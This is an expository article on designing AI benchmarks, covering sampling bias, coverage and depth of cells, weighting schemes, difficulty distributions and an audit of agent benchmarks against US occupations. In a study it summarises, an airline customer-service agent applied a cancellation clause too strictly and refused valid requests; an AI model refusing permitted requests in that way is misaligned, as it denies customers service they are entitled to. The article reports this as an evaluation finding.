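# Designing AI benchmarks that cover capabilities, languages and modalities evenly over time

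## How a benchmark samples the uses of an AI system

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for AI systems, with a rule for scoring the answers, that many groups run so that they can compare results. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the 1960s, when buyers ran benchmark programs on several computers to decide which to buy. In the 1980s, researchers at IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA applied the same practice to speech recognition and machine translation. Developers now publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and lawmakers have begun to rely on benchmarks too. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) gives Article 51 of the EU's AI Act as an example.

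A speech recogniser of the 1980s had one job, and its test could closely resemble that job. People ask a general-purpose language model to draft contracts, find bugs, explain a rash from a photograph or translate a lullaby, and any test covers only a small fraction of such uses. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. Someone who reads that score has little interest in the 500 questions themselves. The score is useful as evidence about uses outside the test, and the strength of that evidence depends heavily on which questions the test includes.

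### An example with two languages

An item is one test question or task, with a rule for scoring the answer. A suite is a set of benchmarks or items that evaluators run together and usually summarise in one score. The target population is all the tasks or uses that the score is meant to support a conclusion about. For example, a suite might have 900 items in English and 100 in other languages, while half of the uses in its target population are in English. (The next section discusses how to choose such weights.) A model might get 90% of the English items right and 50% of the others.

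The model's score on the suite is (810 + 50) / 1,000, or 86%. On the target population, the same model would score 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. The 16-point difference is sampling bias, a systematic gap between a suite's score and the score on the target population caused by the choice of items.

In general, let *q* be a category's share of the suite, *p* its share of the target population and *a* the model's accuracy in it. The bias is the sum of (*q* − *p*) × *a* over all categories, which in the example is 0.4 × 90 − 0.4 × 50 = 16. The score is biased only if the suite's shares differ from the population's and the model's accuracy varies between categories.

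Classifying items only as English or "other" gives two cells, where a cell is one combination of categories. A finer scheme would combine subject, language and modality (the form of an input or output, such as text, image, speech or video), so medical advice in spoken Swahili would be one cell. Ten subjects, twenty languages and four modalities make 800 cells. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one item, so it depends on how finely the uses are divided. The example suite covers 100% of its two cells, but if all its items are text in and text out, it can cover at most 25% of the 800.

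Depth is how many independent items, tasks and datasets test a covered cell. Items often come in families of related questions, and a raw count then overstates depth. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines MGSM, a school mathematics benchmark whose 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) of 0.86 points; allowing for the families gave 1.62. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. Suppose the 100 non-English items above were ten problems in ten translations, and the model solved each problem in every language or in none. The cell would hold only ten independent observations, and the standard error of its 50% score would be about 16 points instead of 5.

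### Why a larger suite does not remove the bias

Chance error shrinks as a suite grows. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score *s* on *n* independent items is the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, or about 1.1 points for the 1,000-item suite. A suite a hundred times larger with the same mix has a standard error of about 0.1 points, but its score is still 86%.

| Suite | Score | Standard error | Bias |
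|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 90% English | 86% | 1.1 points | 16 points |
| 100,000 items, 90% English | 86% | 0.1 points | 16 points |
| 1,000 items, reweighted to 50% English | 70% | 2.5 points | none |

The extra 99,000 items narrow the usual 95% range from roughly 84–88% to 85.8–86.2%, but it is still centred on the wrong number, and 70% is outside both ranges. Miller's formula assumes that the items are random draws from some larger population of questions, and the calculation is correct for a population that is also nine-tenths English. The US standards agency NIST (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the fixed items, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider universe of similar questions. Both are about 86% in the example, and neither measures accuracy on the target population.

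*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) documents the same problem in survey research. It compares three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with the official count. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points by May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a national address list, was off by 4.2 points at its worst, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of ten people. By the same calculation, the 1,000-item and 100,000-item suites are each about as accurate as a random sample of eight uses.

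The analysis rests on an exact identity. The error of a sample mean equals ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ, where *N* is the population size, *n* the sample size, σ the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ the correlation between being in the sample and having a high outcome. In the example, with a population of one million uses, σ is 0.46 and the square-root term is 31.6. A ρ of only 0.011 then produces a 16-point error, so a very slight tendency to pick uses the model handles well is enough to cause an error of that size.

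Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, reproduced the effect on AI data. They used PRISM, a set of conversations in which users rated each language model response on a scale of 1 to 100, and drew samples in which the responses users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear. Treating those samples as random produced a bias that persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals missed the true value far more than 5% of the time. They chose the skew to match a typical opt-in online survey, so the experiment does not estimate how skewed working benchmarks are.

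### What reweighting can repair

If the target shares are known, the evaluator can weight each cell's accuracy by its share. In the example this gives the correct figure, 70%, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. Nearly all of that error comes from the 100 non-English items, which now carry half the weight. The section on budgets covers how to divide items between cells to reduce it. Kawano and colleagues describe the general method, which is to weight every item by the inverse of its probability of selection. The evaluator has to know those probabilities, however, and cannot tell from the scored items alone whether a guess at them was correct.

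Reweighting also needs the right categories. The Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not education, and people without a college degree were still under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points. Similarly, a benchmark suite reweighted by language will still leave out other uses if, say, all its items are exam questions.

Reweighting cannot correct for an empty cell, which is a category of use with no test items. Suppose a system scores 70% on typed uses, speech makes up a fifth of all uses, and the suite has no spoken items. The system's score on the target population could then be anywhere from 56% to 76%, depending on how well it handles speech. An evaluator can use a statistical model to estimate the missing score from similar cells, but the estimate is a prediction whose accuracy depends on how closely the cells resemble each other.

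This mismatch can also change which model looks best. A second model that scores 85% in English and 75% in other languages would lose to the first on the suite, 84% to 86%, but beat it on the target population, 80% to 70%. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), the one direct check, took results for 15 models on MMLU, a collection of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects, and weighted the subjects in three ways: equally, by number of items, and with science and mathematics counted double. The scores changed but the ranking did not, and the leader's margin stayed between 9.8 and 10.7 points. These were mild changes within one English multiple-choice exam, and a shift of language or modality could easily have a larger effect.

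*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark publishers report scores weighted for a few standard settings of use alongside the plain average. The plain average over the 204 tasks of BIG-bench, a large collaborative suite, does not describe typical usage. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers to their own prompts, comes closer, but it reflects the people who visit the site.

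### Two other faults with similar names

A suite can sample the target population perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. For example, multiple-choice licensing questions spread evenly across languages and specialties don't show whether a model giving medical advice asks a patient about other medicines. This is a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. A test that leaves out whole parts of its subject has both poor sampling and poor construct validity. Repeating a test reveals neither fault. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically covering too little of what it targets.

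Social bias is a model's tendency to stereotype people or serve some groups worse than others. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) measured it separately from accuracy. On BBQ, a test of stereotyped answers, the three most accurate models tested were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned in the direction of society's prejudices. A model can be fair or unfair regardless of how balanced the test suite is, but if the suite has no items about a group, evaluators can't see how the model treats that group.

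### Where the bias enters

Benchmarks become skewed through ordinary decisions about what to include, and seldom because their makers set out to favour a model. GLUE, an influential English test of language understanding from the late 2010s, is an example. Raji and colleagues recount that its makers asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped many because they had licensing problems or complicated formats, or because models already did too well on them. The eight or nine tasks left were ones that a circle of researchers found interesting, in the language they worked in, with free data and simple grading.

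Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers read 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences, nearly all from recent years. Of these benchmarks, 12.3% took items only from readily available data, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined space of tasks, including 7.0% that used nothing else. Many (42.6%) drew on earlier benchmarks, and a new benchmark inherits the slant of its source. The reviewers give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from them leaves out hard arithmetic.

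Grading further narrows the choice of tasks. Of these benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching against a stored answer for at least part of their scoring, while 13.0% used human ratings. Work with many acceptable results, such as advising a client or editing an essay, is hard to score by exact matching and expensive to score with human ratings. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages involve judgement, with moderate agreement when two reviewers coded the same article, and the review excluded benchmarks that need audio or video. The gap between 39% and 17% is wide enough to hold despite these limitations.

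English sources influence even image datasets. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, took its categories from an English dictionary database. The United States was the source of 45% of its images, while China and India were the source of about 1% each.

Developers apply the last filter after the items exist, when they choose which results to publish. Liang and colleagues listed the datasets on which more than 40 language models had been tested. The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. The two papers had different purposes, and Liang and colleagues allege no impropriety, but readers comparing published scores still see only the results each developer selected.

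### From "no general benchmark" to HELM's grid

Raji and colleagues concluded from cases like GLUE and ImageNet that no dataset can measure general ability, because every dataset is finite and made from somebody's point of view. They argued that expanding a dataset will not solve this. They compared general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world, sorted into arbitrary rooms. They recommended benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions.

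A panel of 1,000 people represented all American adults quite well, so a benchmark's finite size alone cannot be the obstacle. But the pollster had a list of addresses to draw from, and there is no list of everything people do or will do with an AI system. The 2021 argument still holds on this point.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM, 2022) starts from the premise that any benchmark suite is incomplete and tries to show what is missing. It first defines a grid of scenarios, each combining a task, a domain (what kind of text, by or about whom, from when) and a language, such as toxicity detection in Arabic tweets from Egypt. It then selects 16 core scenarios to test, all in English, covering six kinds of task. Comparing the selection with the grid reveals what is untested, including question answering in neglected English dialects and text written by elderly people.

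HELM's best-known figures cover only its 16 core scenarios rather than its full grid. Before the project, the average model had results on 17.9% of these scenarios, or about three, even counting every published test the authors could find. HELM raised this to 96.0% across 30 models, with technical failures accounting for the rest. This made the models much easier to compare, since they were now tested on the same questions under the same conditions, but the percentages don't measure what share of real uses the 16 scenarios represent.

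The grid's list of tasks came from the subject tracks of a 2022 research conference, so researchers' interests shaped both the grid and the sample drawn from it. To save effort, the authors also aimed to cover tasks, domains and languages separately rather than in every combination, which can leave most cells empty. For example, a suite that tests ten subjects in English and one of those subjects in twenty languages, including English, covers every subject and every language but fills only 29 of 200 cells.

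Later reviews of benchmark quality suggest that the field has paid little attention to noise and even less to missing cells. In *BetterBench*, Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that quality varied widely and most benchmarks did not report statistical significance. None of the 14 design criteria in *BetterBench* concerns how well the items represent the uses. In Bean and colleagues' larger set, 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies for the European Commission's research centre, list biased dataset creation and an excessive focus on text among the recurring complaints.

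In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) rated 26 popular benchmarks from 0 to 100 on how well they guard against known ways of misleading their users. Five scored above 80 on consistency, which is largely about random variation, but none scored above 59 on comprehensiveness, and MMLU scored 50. The ratings are expert judgements based on public documents, and some raters had helped build benchmarks on the list. A benchmark could have scored high on comprehensiveness by limiting its claims to what its items cover, but 16 of the 26 had no safeguard against defining their task too broadly for any set of items to cover reasonably well.

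## What uniform coverage means and when to aim for it

Uniform coverage means giving every cell of a stated classification equal weight in testing. It is one of several ways to combine cell scores into one score, and the results can differ widely. Suppose 90% of a system's users write in language A, where the system scores 90, and 10% write in language B, where it scores 40. Weighting each language by its share of users gives 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85. Weighting them equally gives 65, and judging the system by its worst cell gives 40.

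Weighting by possible harm also requires estimating how much worse a failure in one cell is than a failure in another. If a failure in language B does three times the damage, the weights are 9 to 3 instead of 9 to 1, and the score is 77.5. The weights become equal only at nine times the damage, so an evaluator who offers equal weights as a measure of harm is assuming that failures in the rarer use are nine times as bad.

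| Summary | Score | Question it answers | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by use | 85 | How well does the system handle a typical use today? | Shares of use |
| Weight by harm (failures in B three times as bad) | 77.5 | How well does it avoid damage overall? | Shares of use and relative harm |
| Uniform | 65 | How well does it do in a typical cell? | A list of cells |
| Worst cell | 40 | How badly does it serve the worst-served group? | A list of cells, with many items in each |

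In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021), Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig give a language with *n* speakers a weight proportional to *n* raised to a power τ. At τ = 1 every speaker counts equally, at τ = 0 each of the world's roughly 6,500 languages counts equally, and values in between are compromises. At τ = 0.5, a nine-to-one ratio of speakers becomes a three-to-one ratio of weights, so the example again scores 77.5. They found that with τ near 1, better technology would raise the weighted total most for populous languages such as Mandarin and Hindi. Intermediate values favoured large but poorly served languages such as Amharic, Yoruba and Kurdish, and values near 0 favoured the languages of small communities, such as Warlpiri and North Sami.

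### Weights from use, harm and the worst cell

Weighting by use is the natural choice for predicting how satisfied current users will be, but people use a system less where it works badly. A Swahili speaker who gives up on Swahili and types in English, for example, adds to the weight of English. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, examined 686,722 conversations between people in 227 countries and Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. They found that English was heavily over-represented among users in Asia and Africa, and that the languages models handled poorly were especially rare.

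Some people don't use the system at all. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compared AI use across 147 countries and economies, adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age. Where the dominant language has little digital text, about 10% of working-age people used AI, and the adjusted shortfall was 2.1 percentage points, or roughly a fifth of that figure (95% interval 4% to 38%). Two of the four estimation methods gave intervals that just included zero. If language B had a shortfall of that size, correcting it would raise B's share from 10% to about 12% and lower the use-weighted score only from 85 to 84. Switching to English could distort the weights more, but neither study estimates how much demand it hides.

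Harm weights depend on judgement. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested language models for demographic and other biases in nine kinds of application. They gave each application a weight based on how much harm a biased answer could do, with 3 for severe harm (such as in medical decisions and recruitment), 2 for moderate harm (such as in education) and 1 for mild harm (such as in news summaries). They acknowledge that the tiers are subjective. For example, they rate translation as moderate but say that medical translation would belong in the severe tier. The weights also apply to each dataset separately, so medicine, which has two datasets, counts twice as much as law, which has one, even though both are in the severe tier.

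Scoring a system by its worst cell requires no weights. *Average Is Not Enough* (2023) describes the plain average as a utilitarian choice and the minimum as a prioritarian one, which puts the worst-off first. But the minimum can mislead when each cell has few items. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 70% in each of 20 cells, and each cell has 25 items. The standard error in a cell is about 9 points, so the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be near 53% because of sampling error alone.

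Averaging over a small group of bad results reduces this problem. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and averaged each model's worst 5%, or about 45 prompts. These averages were far worse than the ordinary ones, but they ranked the models in almost the same order, with only two neighbours changing places.

A model with a good average score can still perform unevenly. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared 13 model variants on 11 multilingual datasets and found that models with better overall performance did not necessarily have smaller differences between languages.

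### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

The most developed mathematical argument for equal weights concerns difficulty rather than language or subject. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places every item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). A model has an expected score *s*(*z*) at each difficulty *z*, and its benchmark score is the average of *s*(*z*) over the items. Each of the *n* items adds a weight of 1/*n* at its difficulty, so a benchmark with many easy items weights easy problems heavily, whether or not its makers intended that.

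Let Δ(*z*) be one model's lead over another at difficulty *z*. The lead on the benchmark is the average of Δ over the items, but the lead that matters is the average over a target distribution, which describes how difficult the intended uses are. Sun and colleagues measure the mismatch between the distribution of item difficulties and the target distribution by the Wasserstein distance, *W*. This is the smallest average distance that the items would have to move along the difficulty scale to reproduce the target.

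Their first theorem limits the resulting error. If the lead never changes faster than *L* per unit of difficulty, moving an item a distance *d* changes the lead there by at most *L* × *d*. Averaging over all the moves gives

|benchmark lead − target lead| ≤ *L* × *W*.

If the true lead on the target is larger than *L* × *W*, the benchmark will rank the better model first. For example, MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has a mismatch *W* of 0.164 against a uniform target. If the lead changes by no more than 5 points per tenth of the scale, *L* is 0.5 and the mismatch causes an error of at most 8.2 points. When both models attempt every item eight times, chance adds an error of up to about 4.3 points, with 95% confidence. More attempts reduce the chance error but not the error from the mismatch. *L* varies between pairs of models, so a large mismatch shows only that a ranking could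 be wrong.

Sun and colleagues measured how far item difficulty departs from a uniform distribution in 25 popular benchmarks across seven fields, including mathematics, coding, medicine and agent tasks. For most of them, they estimated each item's difficulty from the results of 12 models of widely differing ability. Ten benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and the largest was 0.178, for the school science test ScienceQA. The mismatch estimates had standard deviations of 0.006 to 0.020, so a few benchmarks near the 0.10 cut-off could fall on either side of it.

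They also measured each benchmark's widest gap, meaning the longest stretch of the scale with no items. Eight benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10, and six of these had 50 items or fewer. Only HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, exceeded 0.10 on both measures. The larger benchmarks mostly had items clustered at certain difficulties, while the small ones had too few items to cover the scale.

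In a further experiment, they discarded items from eight mathematics benchmarks to make the remaining difficulties more even. They then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while discarding the same number at random gave 0.895. Most of the gain came from two or three benchmarks. Evening out difficulty can therefore make one mathematics test agree better with others, which is useful, but all eight tests might still omit the same things.

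### Equal weights under ignorance

Sun and colleagues' second theorem gives a reason to compare a benchmark with a uniform distribution. Suppose an evaluator knows one model's average lead over another across the whole difficulty scale, but not at which difficulties the lead occurs. The evaluator chooses how to weight the difficulties, and an adversary then arranges the lead in the least favourable way. Uniform weights always return the known average, but any other weights can return less because the adversary can put the lead where the weights are small.

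The same reasoning applies to a finite list of cells. Suppose a new model leads an old one by 10 points on the plain average of languages A and B. With equal weights, the lead is 10 points however it is split between the two languages. With weights of 90% for A and 10% for B, the new model could be 62 points behind, since it could trail by 80 points in A and lead by 100 in B.

The guarantee depends heavily on what the evaluator knows at the start. Here the evaluator knows the plain average, which already weights every part of the scale equally. Suppose the evaluator instead knows that the new model leads by 10 points when scores are weighted by use, with 90% of the weight on A and 10% on B. Those weights always return 10, while equal weights could return −39, if the new model leads by 22 points in A and trails by 100 in B. The safest weights are the ones that define the known average, so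 the theorem gives no independent reason to prefer equal weights to use weights.

Uniformity also depends on the difficulty scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, replacing each difficulty *z* by *z*² keeps the items in the same order but shrinks the easier half of the scale to a quarter, so uniform weights would give those items 25% of the total instead of 50%. If the scale ranked items from easiest to hardest at equal intervals, every benchmark would be uniform. Sun and colleagues have a reason for their scale, since equal steps on it correspond to equal changes in the log-odds of solving an item. However, they rescale it so that each benchmark's easiest item is at 0 and its hardest at 1. If the original difficulties run from −2 to 2, adding one item at 6 squeezes all the old items into the lower half.

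Sun and colleagues present uniform weights as a neutral default when there is no prior information, and they accept a non-uniform benchmark if it matches its purpose. Evaluators usually know something about how much different languages and subjects are used, so uniform coverage of them needs a practical justification. It makes sense when the purpose is to find weak cells, when a product or modality is too new to have usage records, or when those records reflect poor service in the past. It is the wrong choice for predicting how well a system will serve its current users on average.

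An evaluator can choose the number of test items in each cell separately from the cell's weight in the headline score. Equal numbers of items make the cell scores about equally precise, and the evaluator can then weight those scores by use, harm or anything else. Filling every cell costs money, and the section on budgets discusses when to depart from equal numbers.

### Improvements inside a gap

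The third theorem concerns detecting progress during training. Let *G* be the widest gap between neighbouring items on the difficulty scale, and suppose a model improves by at least some fixed amount throughout a band of width *w*. If *w* is no larger than *G*, the whole band may lie between two items. The model's chance of success on every item is then unchanged, so no statistical test can detect the improvement more often than it raises a false alarm, however many times the evaluator repeats the benchmark. If *w* is larger than *G*, the band must contain at least one item, and the evaluator can detect the improvement by repeating the benchmark enough times.

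The theorem applies most directly to separate cells. A suite without spoken Swahili cannot register an improvement that is confined to spoken Swahili.

On a difficulty scale, the theorem requires a stranger kind of improvement, in which an AI model gets better at problems of middling difficulty but not at slightly easier or harder ones. The one-parameter model that Sun and colleagues used to estimate difficulty does not allow this. It comes from item response theory, a statistical framework for exams, and in it the chance of solving an item depends only on the AI model's ability minus the item's difficulty, so an increase in ability improves the chances on every item. On the original, unstretched scale, a rise in ability from 0 to 0.5 adds 12 percentage points to the chance of solving an item of difficulty 0, and adds 4 and 6 points for items two units easier and two units harder. Items on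 either side of a gap would therefore show the improvement.

The data do not show which description is right. Sun and colleagues tried to fit models with two or three separate abilities, which would allow more uneven progress, but most of the fits did not converge.

BenchFill fills gaps in a benchmark by having a language model rewrite existing items to reach a target difficulty. It measures each new item's difficulty by running the same panel of models on it, then uses the items closest to the target as starting points for the next round. In a test on eight benchmarks, all 24 final items passed human review. Adding three items to a benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 33% on average, compared with 18% for a simpler rewriting method with the same budget and 35% for perfectly placed items.

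They also tested whether filling gaps helps detect progress. They fine-tuned three models to improve near one gap in each of three editions of the AIME mathematics competition, and ran every item 32 times before and after fine-tuning. The original 30 items showed no significant gain in any case. Adding one BenchFill item made the gain significant in all three cases, but adding one item from the simpler method instead did not make it significant in any.

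The reported averages imply that the added item's pass rate rose by 72, 84 and 100 points, while the average over the other 30 items rose by only 0.1 to 1.0 points. A model can therefore improve greatly on one item and barely improve on the others, at least when somebody trains it to do so. One cannot tell from a single item whether the model improved on problems of that difficulty in general or only on problems closely resembling that item.

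### Splitting and merging cells

Languages and subjects have no natural scale, so the uniform score depends on how the evaluator divides them into cells. Suppose an evaluator divides language B into two dialects and the system scores 40 in each. The uniform score falls from 65 to 57. Dividing language A instead into three regional varieties, each with a score of 90, raises it from 65 to 77.5, although the system has not changed in either case. The use-weighted score stays at 85, because the parts of a divided cell share its users. The worst-cell score also stays at 40 here, but in general dividing cells can lower it and never raise it, since a cell's average can hide a weak part.

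To cover categories evenly, an evaluator first has to define them. *Average Is Not Enough* discusses whether to treat the Indo-European languages as one group or average over subfamilies such as Slavic and Germanic, and concludes that the choice is a matter of opinion. A developer could also exploit this choice to raise a model's score, by splitting its strong categories into many smaller ones and leaving its weak categories whole.

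One possible defence against duplicate tasks is to weight tasks so that adding copies does not change the result. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed doing this with Nash averaging, which treats evaluation as a game between one player who chooses a system and another who chooses a task, and takes the task weights from the game's equilibrium. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that this method leaves no way to give important tasks more weight, and that the equilibrium may give weight to only a few of many tasks.

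In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) study near-copies of tasks, which are more common than exact copies. Ideally, the copies would together carry exactly the weight of the original. The paper proves that this conflicts with two other reasonable requirements, that symmetrically placed tasks get equal weights and that nearly identical tasks get nearly equal ones. Its solution meets a weaker requirement, that adding a near-copy may change the weights of nearby tasks but barely affects distant ones. This requires the evaluator to define a distance between tasks. Spanish and Portuguese are close if distance is based on vocabulary but far apart if it is based on who speaks them, so choosing a distance raises the same problem as choosing categories.

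### Publishing the cells

A better way to handle arbitrary categories is to state the classification and publish the score and number of items for every cell. Anyone who sees 90 for A and 40 for B can compute all the summaries in the table above, or weight the scores by the share of their own users in each category, so a hospital and a game studio don't need to agree on weights. Readers can also merge published cells, but to split them they need results for individual items, labelled by language, subject and modality.

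Cell scores also show differences between systems with similar totals. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by at most 5 percentage points, and found that some pairs had clearly different strengths across subjects and skills.

Some benchmark makers now publish results under several weightings. *SQBench* (2026), a set of 220 workplace tasks in three layers, compares its main weighting with four alternatives. Weighting the layers equally gave a rank correlation of 0.976 with the main ranking and kept nine of the top ten systems, though the middle of the ranking was less stable. *HandWorldBench* (2026), a test of models that simulate human and robot hands, gives equal weight to six categories rather than to its 17 separate metrics. Under other weights, the leader on real robot hands stayed first, but some models moved by three positions.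 Each comparison changes the weights fairly modestly within a single benchmark, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a suite moved most of its weight to neglected languages.

*PowerBench* (2026), which measures bias in how language models respond to requests that would shift power, shows why a second weighting also needs checking. It reports averages over models weighted equally and weighted by usage. Because one model accounts for 40% of the usage weight, the paper repeats the analysis without it, and the main usage-weighted results hold. These weights apply to models rather than cells, but one language could dominate a use-weighted score in the same way.

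People may still rely on a single number even when the score for each cell is published. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an overall score that the developers used as a target when improving the model. They averaged the evaluations within each category, then averaged the categories with equal weight. Under that formula, an evaluation in a category with two evaluations counts five times as much as one in a category with ten.

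### How an average hides a broken cell

A suite's average score may barely reflect a weakness that the suite covers. Suppose a suite has *N* items, and before a defect appeared the system passed *b* of the items it can affect. The defect can lower the score by at most *b*/*N*, which happens if all *b* items now fail. If a 200-item suite has ten items on cancelling a booking and the system solves all ten, losing that ability completely lowers the score by 5 points. If the system solved only six, the score can fall by at most 3 points. For a suite of this size with a score near 70%, the standard error is about 3 points, so either drop could be mistaken for chance variation.

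Uniform weights do not remove this limit. If each of *M* cells has equal weight, a complete failure in one cell lowers the average by at most 100/*M* points, or an eighth of a point for the 800-cell classification in the previous section. A finer classification shows coverage in more detail but gives each cell less influence on the average.

*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) compared generated and hand-written tests of an AI agent for airline customer service. A language model extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy and wrote three scenarios for each. Yadav then introduced seven faults, one at a time, and ran these 90 scenarios and 50 hand-written tasks for each fault. A fault counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. The generated scenarios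 detected one of the seven faults, and the hand-written tasks detected none.

Yadav could identify in advance which items five of the faults should affect. For four of these faults, the limit *b*/*N* was 10 points or less on both suites, so the direct effect alone could not have exceeded the threshold. The threshold was a convention, and if it had been 5 points, this would have been true of only one fault. A high limit did not guarantee detection. Cutting the policy document to its first 40% could have lowered the generated suite's pass rate by up to 49 points, but lowered it by only 2.

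In the clearest case, the agent's tool for cancelling reservations was removed. Seven of the 50 hand-written tasks needed the tool, and the agent had passed three of them. Without it, the agent failed all seven, yet its total rose from 25 passes to 27 because random variation on the other tasks added more passes than were lost. In a similar case from a retail version of the test, the agent failed all six relevant tasks it had previously passed, yet its total rose from 20 to 21 out of 48.

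Scoring only the relevant tasks exposed the fault, which lowered the score by 43 points in both settings. In repeated runs of the airline tasks, the difference was 14 points rather than 43, because the agent without the tool passed none of 21 attempts and the intact agent passed only 3. Small cells are noisy, so a report of cell scores needs repeated runs and error margins. Yadav tested one example of each fault on a single agent model, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the limit *b*/*N* is arithmetic and applies to any average that counts items equally.

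Cell scores can also show improvements that are not visible in the total. Deleting the clause on cancellation within 24 hours raised the pass rate by 31 points on the 13 tasks that involved it, because the original agent had applied the clause too strictly and refused valid requests.

However, a cell score helps only if the categories match the failure. One fault made the agent transfer every customer to a human. It raised the share of hand-written airline conversations with a transfer from 36% to 84%, across many kinds of request. In the retail test, no hand-written task was classified under transfers, so the limit for that cell was zero, but the overall pass rate fell by a detectable 17 points, revealing a fault that the cell scores would have missed. Yadav suggests adding categories based on what the agent does, such as which tools it calls and whether it hands over to a person.

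## Which capabilities and kinds of work benchmarks test

A coverage audit sorts existing test items into categories and counts how many fall into each. The auditor starts with a classification drawn up for another purpose, such as a government list of occupations. If the categories came from the benchmarks themselves, each would contain at least one item and the audit could never find a gap. The auditor then assigns every item to one or more categories and has people check a sample of the assignments. Finally, the auditor measures coverage and depth, and compares each category's share of the items with its share of the target population.

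### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) audited 43 benchmarks containing a total of 72,342 tasks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. They built two classifications of work from O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations. The first divides work by domain into 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, and then into occupations and their typical tasks. The second divides work by skill into 41 activities that many occupations share, such as getting information or working with computers.

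OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled each task with every domain and skill it involved, based on the task's description. It assigned at least one valid domain to 91.2% of the tasks and at least one valid skill to 95.5%. Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills, which correspond to 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. Skill coverage is higher because even a task in a narrow field can involve finding information, analysing it and writing it up.

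| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families covered | Activities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional documents and other work products) | 220 | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | 24 of 41 (58.5%) |
| TheAgentCompany (work in a simulated company) | 175 | 7 of 23 (30.4%) | 23 of 41 (56.1%) |
| SWE-bench (repairs to existing software) | 2,294 | 3 of 23 (13.0%) | 7 of 41 (17.1%) |
| WebShop (purchases on a simulated website) | 12,251 | 2 of 23 (8.7%) | 5 of 41 (12.2%) |
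| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 13 of 23 (56.5%) | 35 of 41 (85.4%) |

WebShop has 56 times as many tasks as GDPval but covers fewer than a fifth as many job families. Its many tasks make the random error in a shopping score very small, but they don't measure other kinds of work. The other 42 benchmarks together add only two job families to GDPval's eleven.

The 56.5% figure counts job families, so coverage of the 743 occupations that involve computer use could be far lower. One accounting task is enough for business and financial operations to count as covered, even if no task concerns budget analysts.

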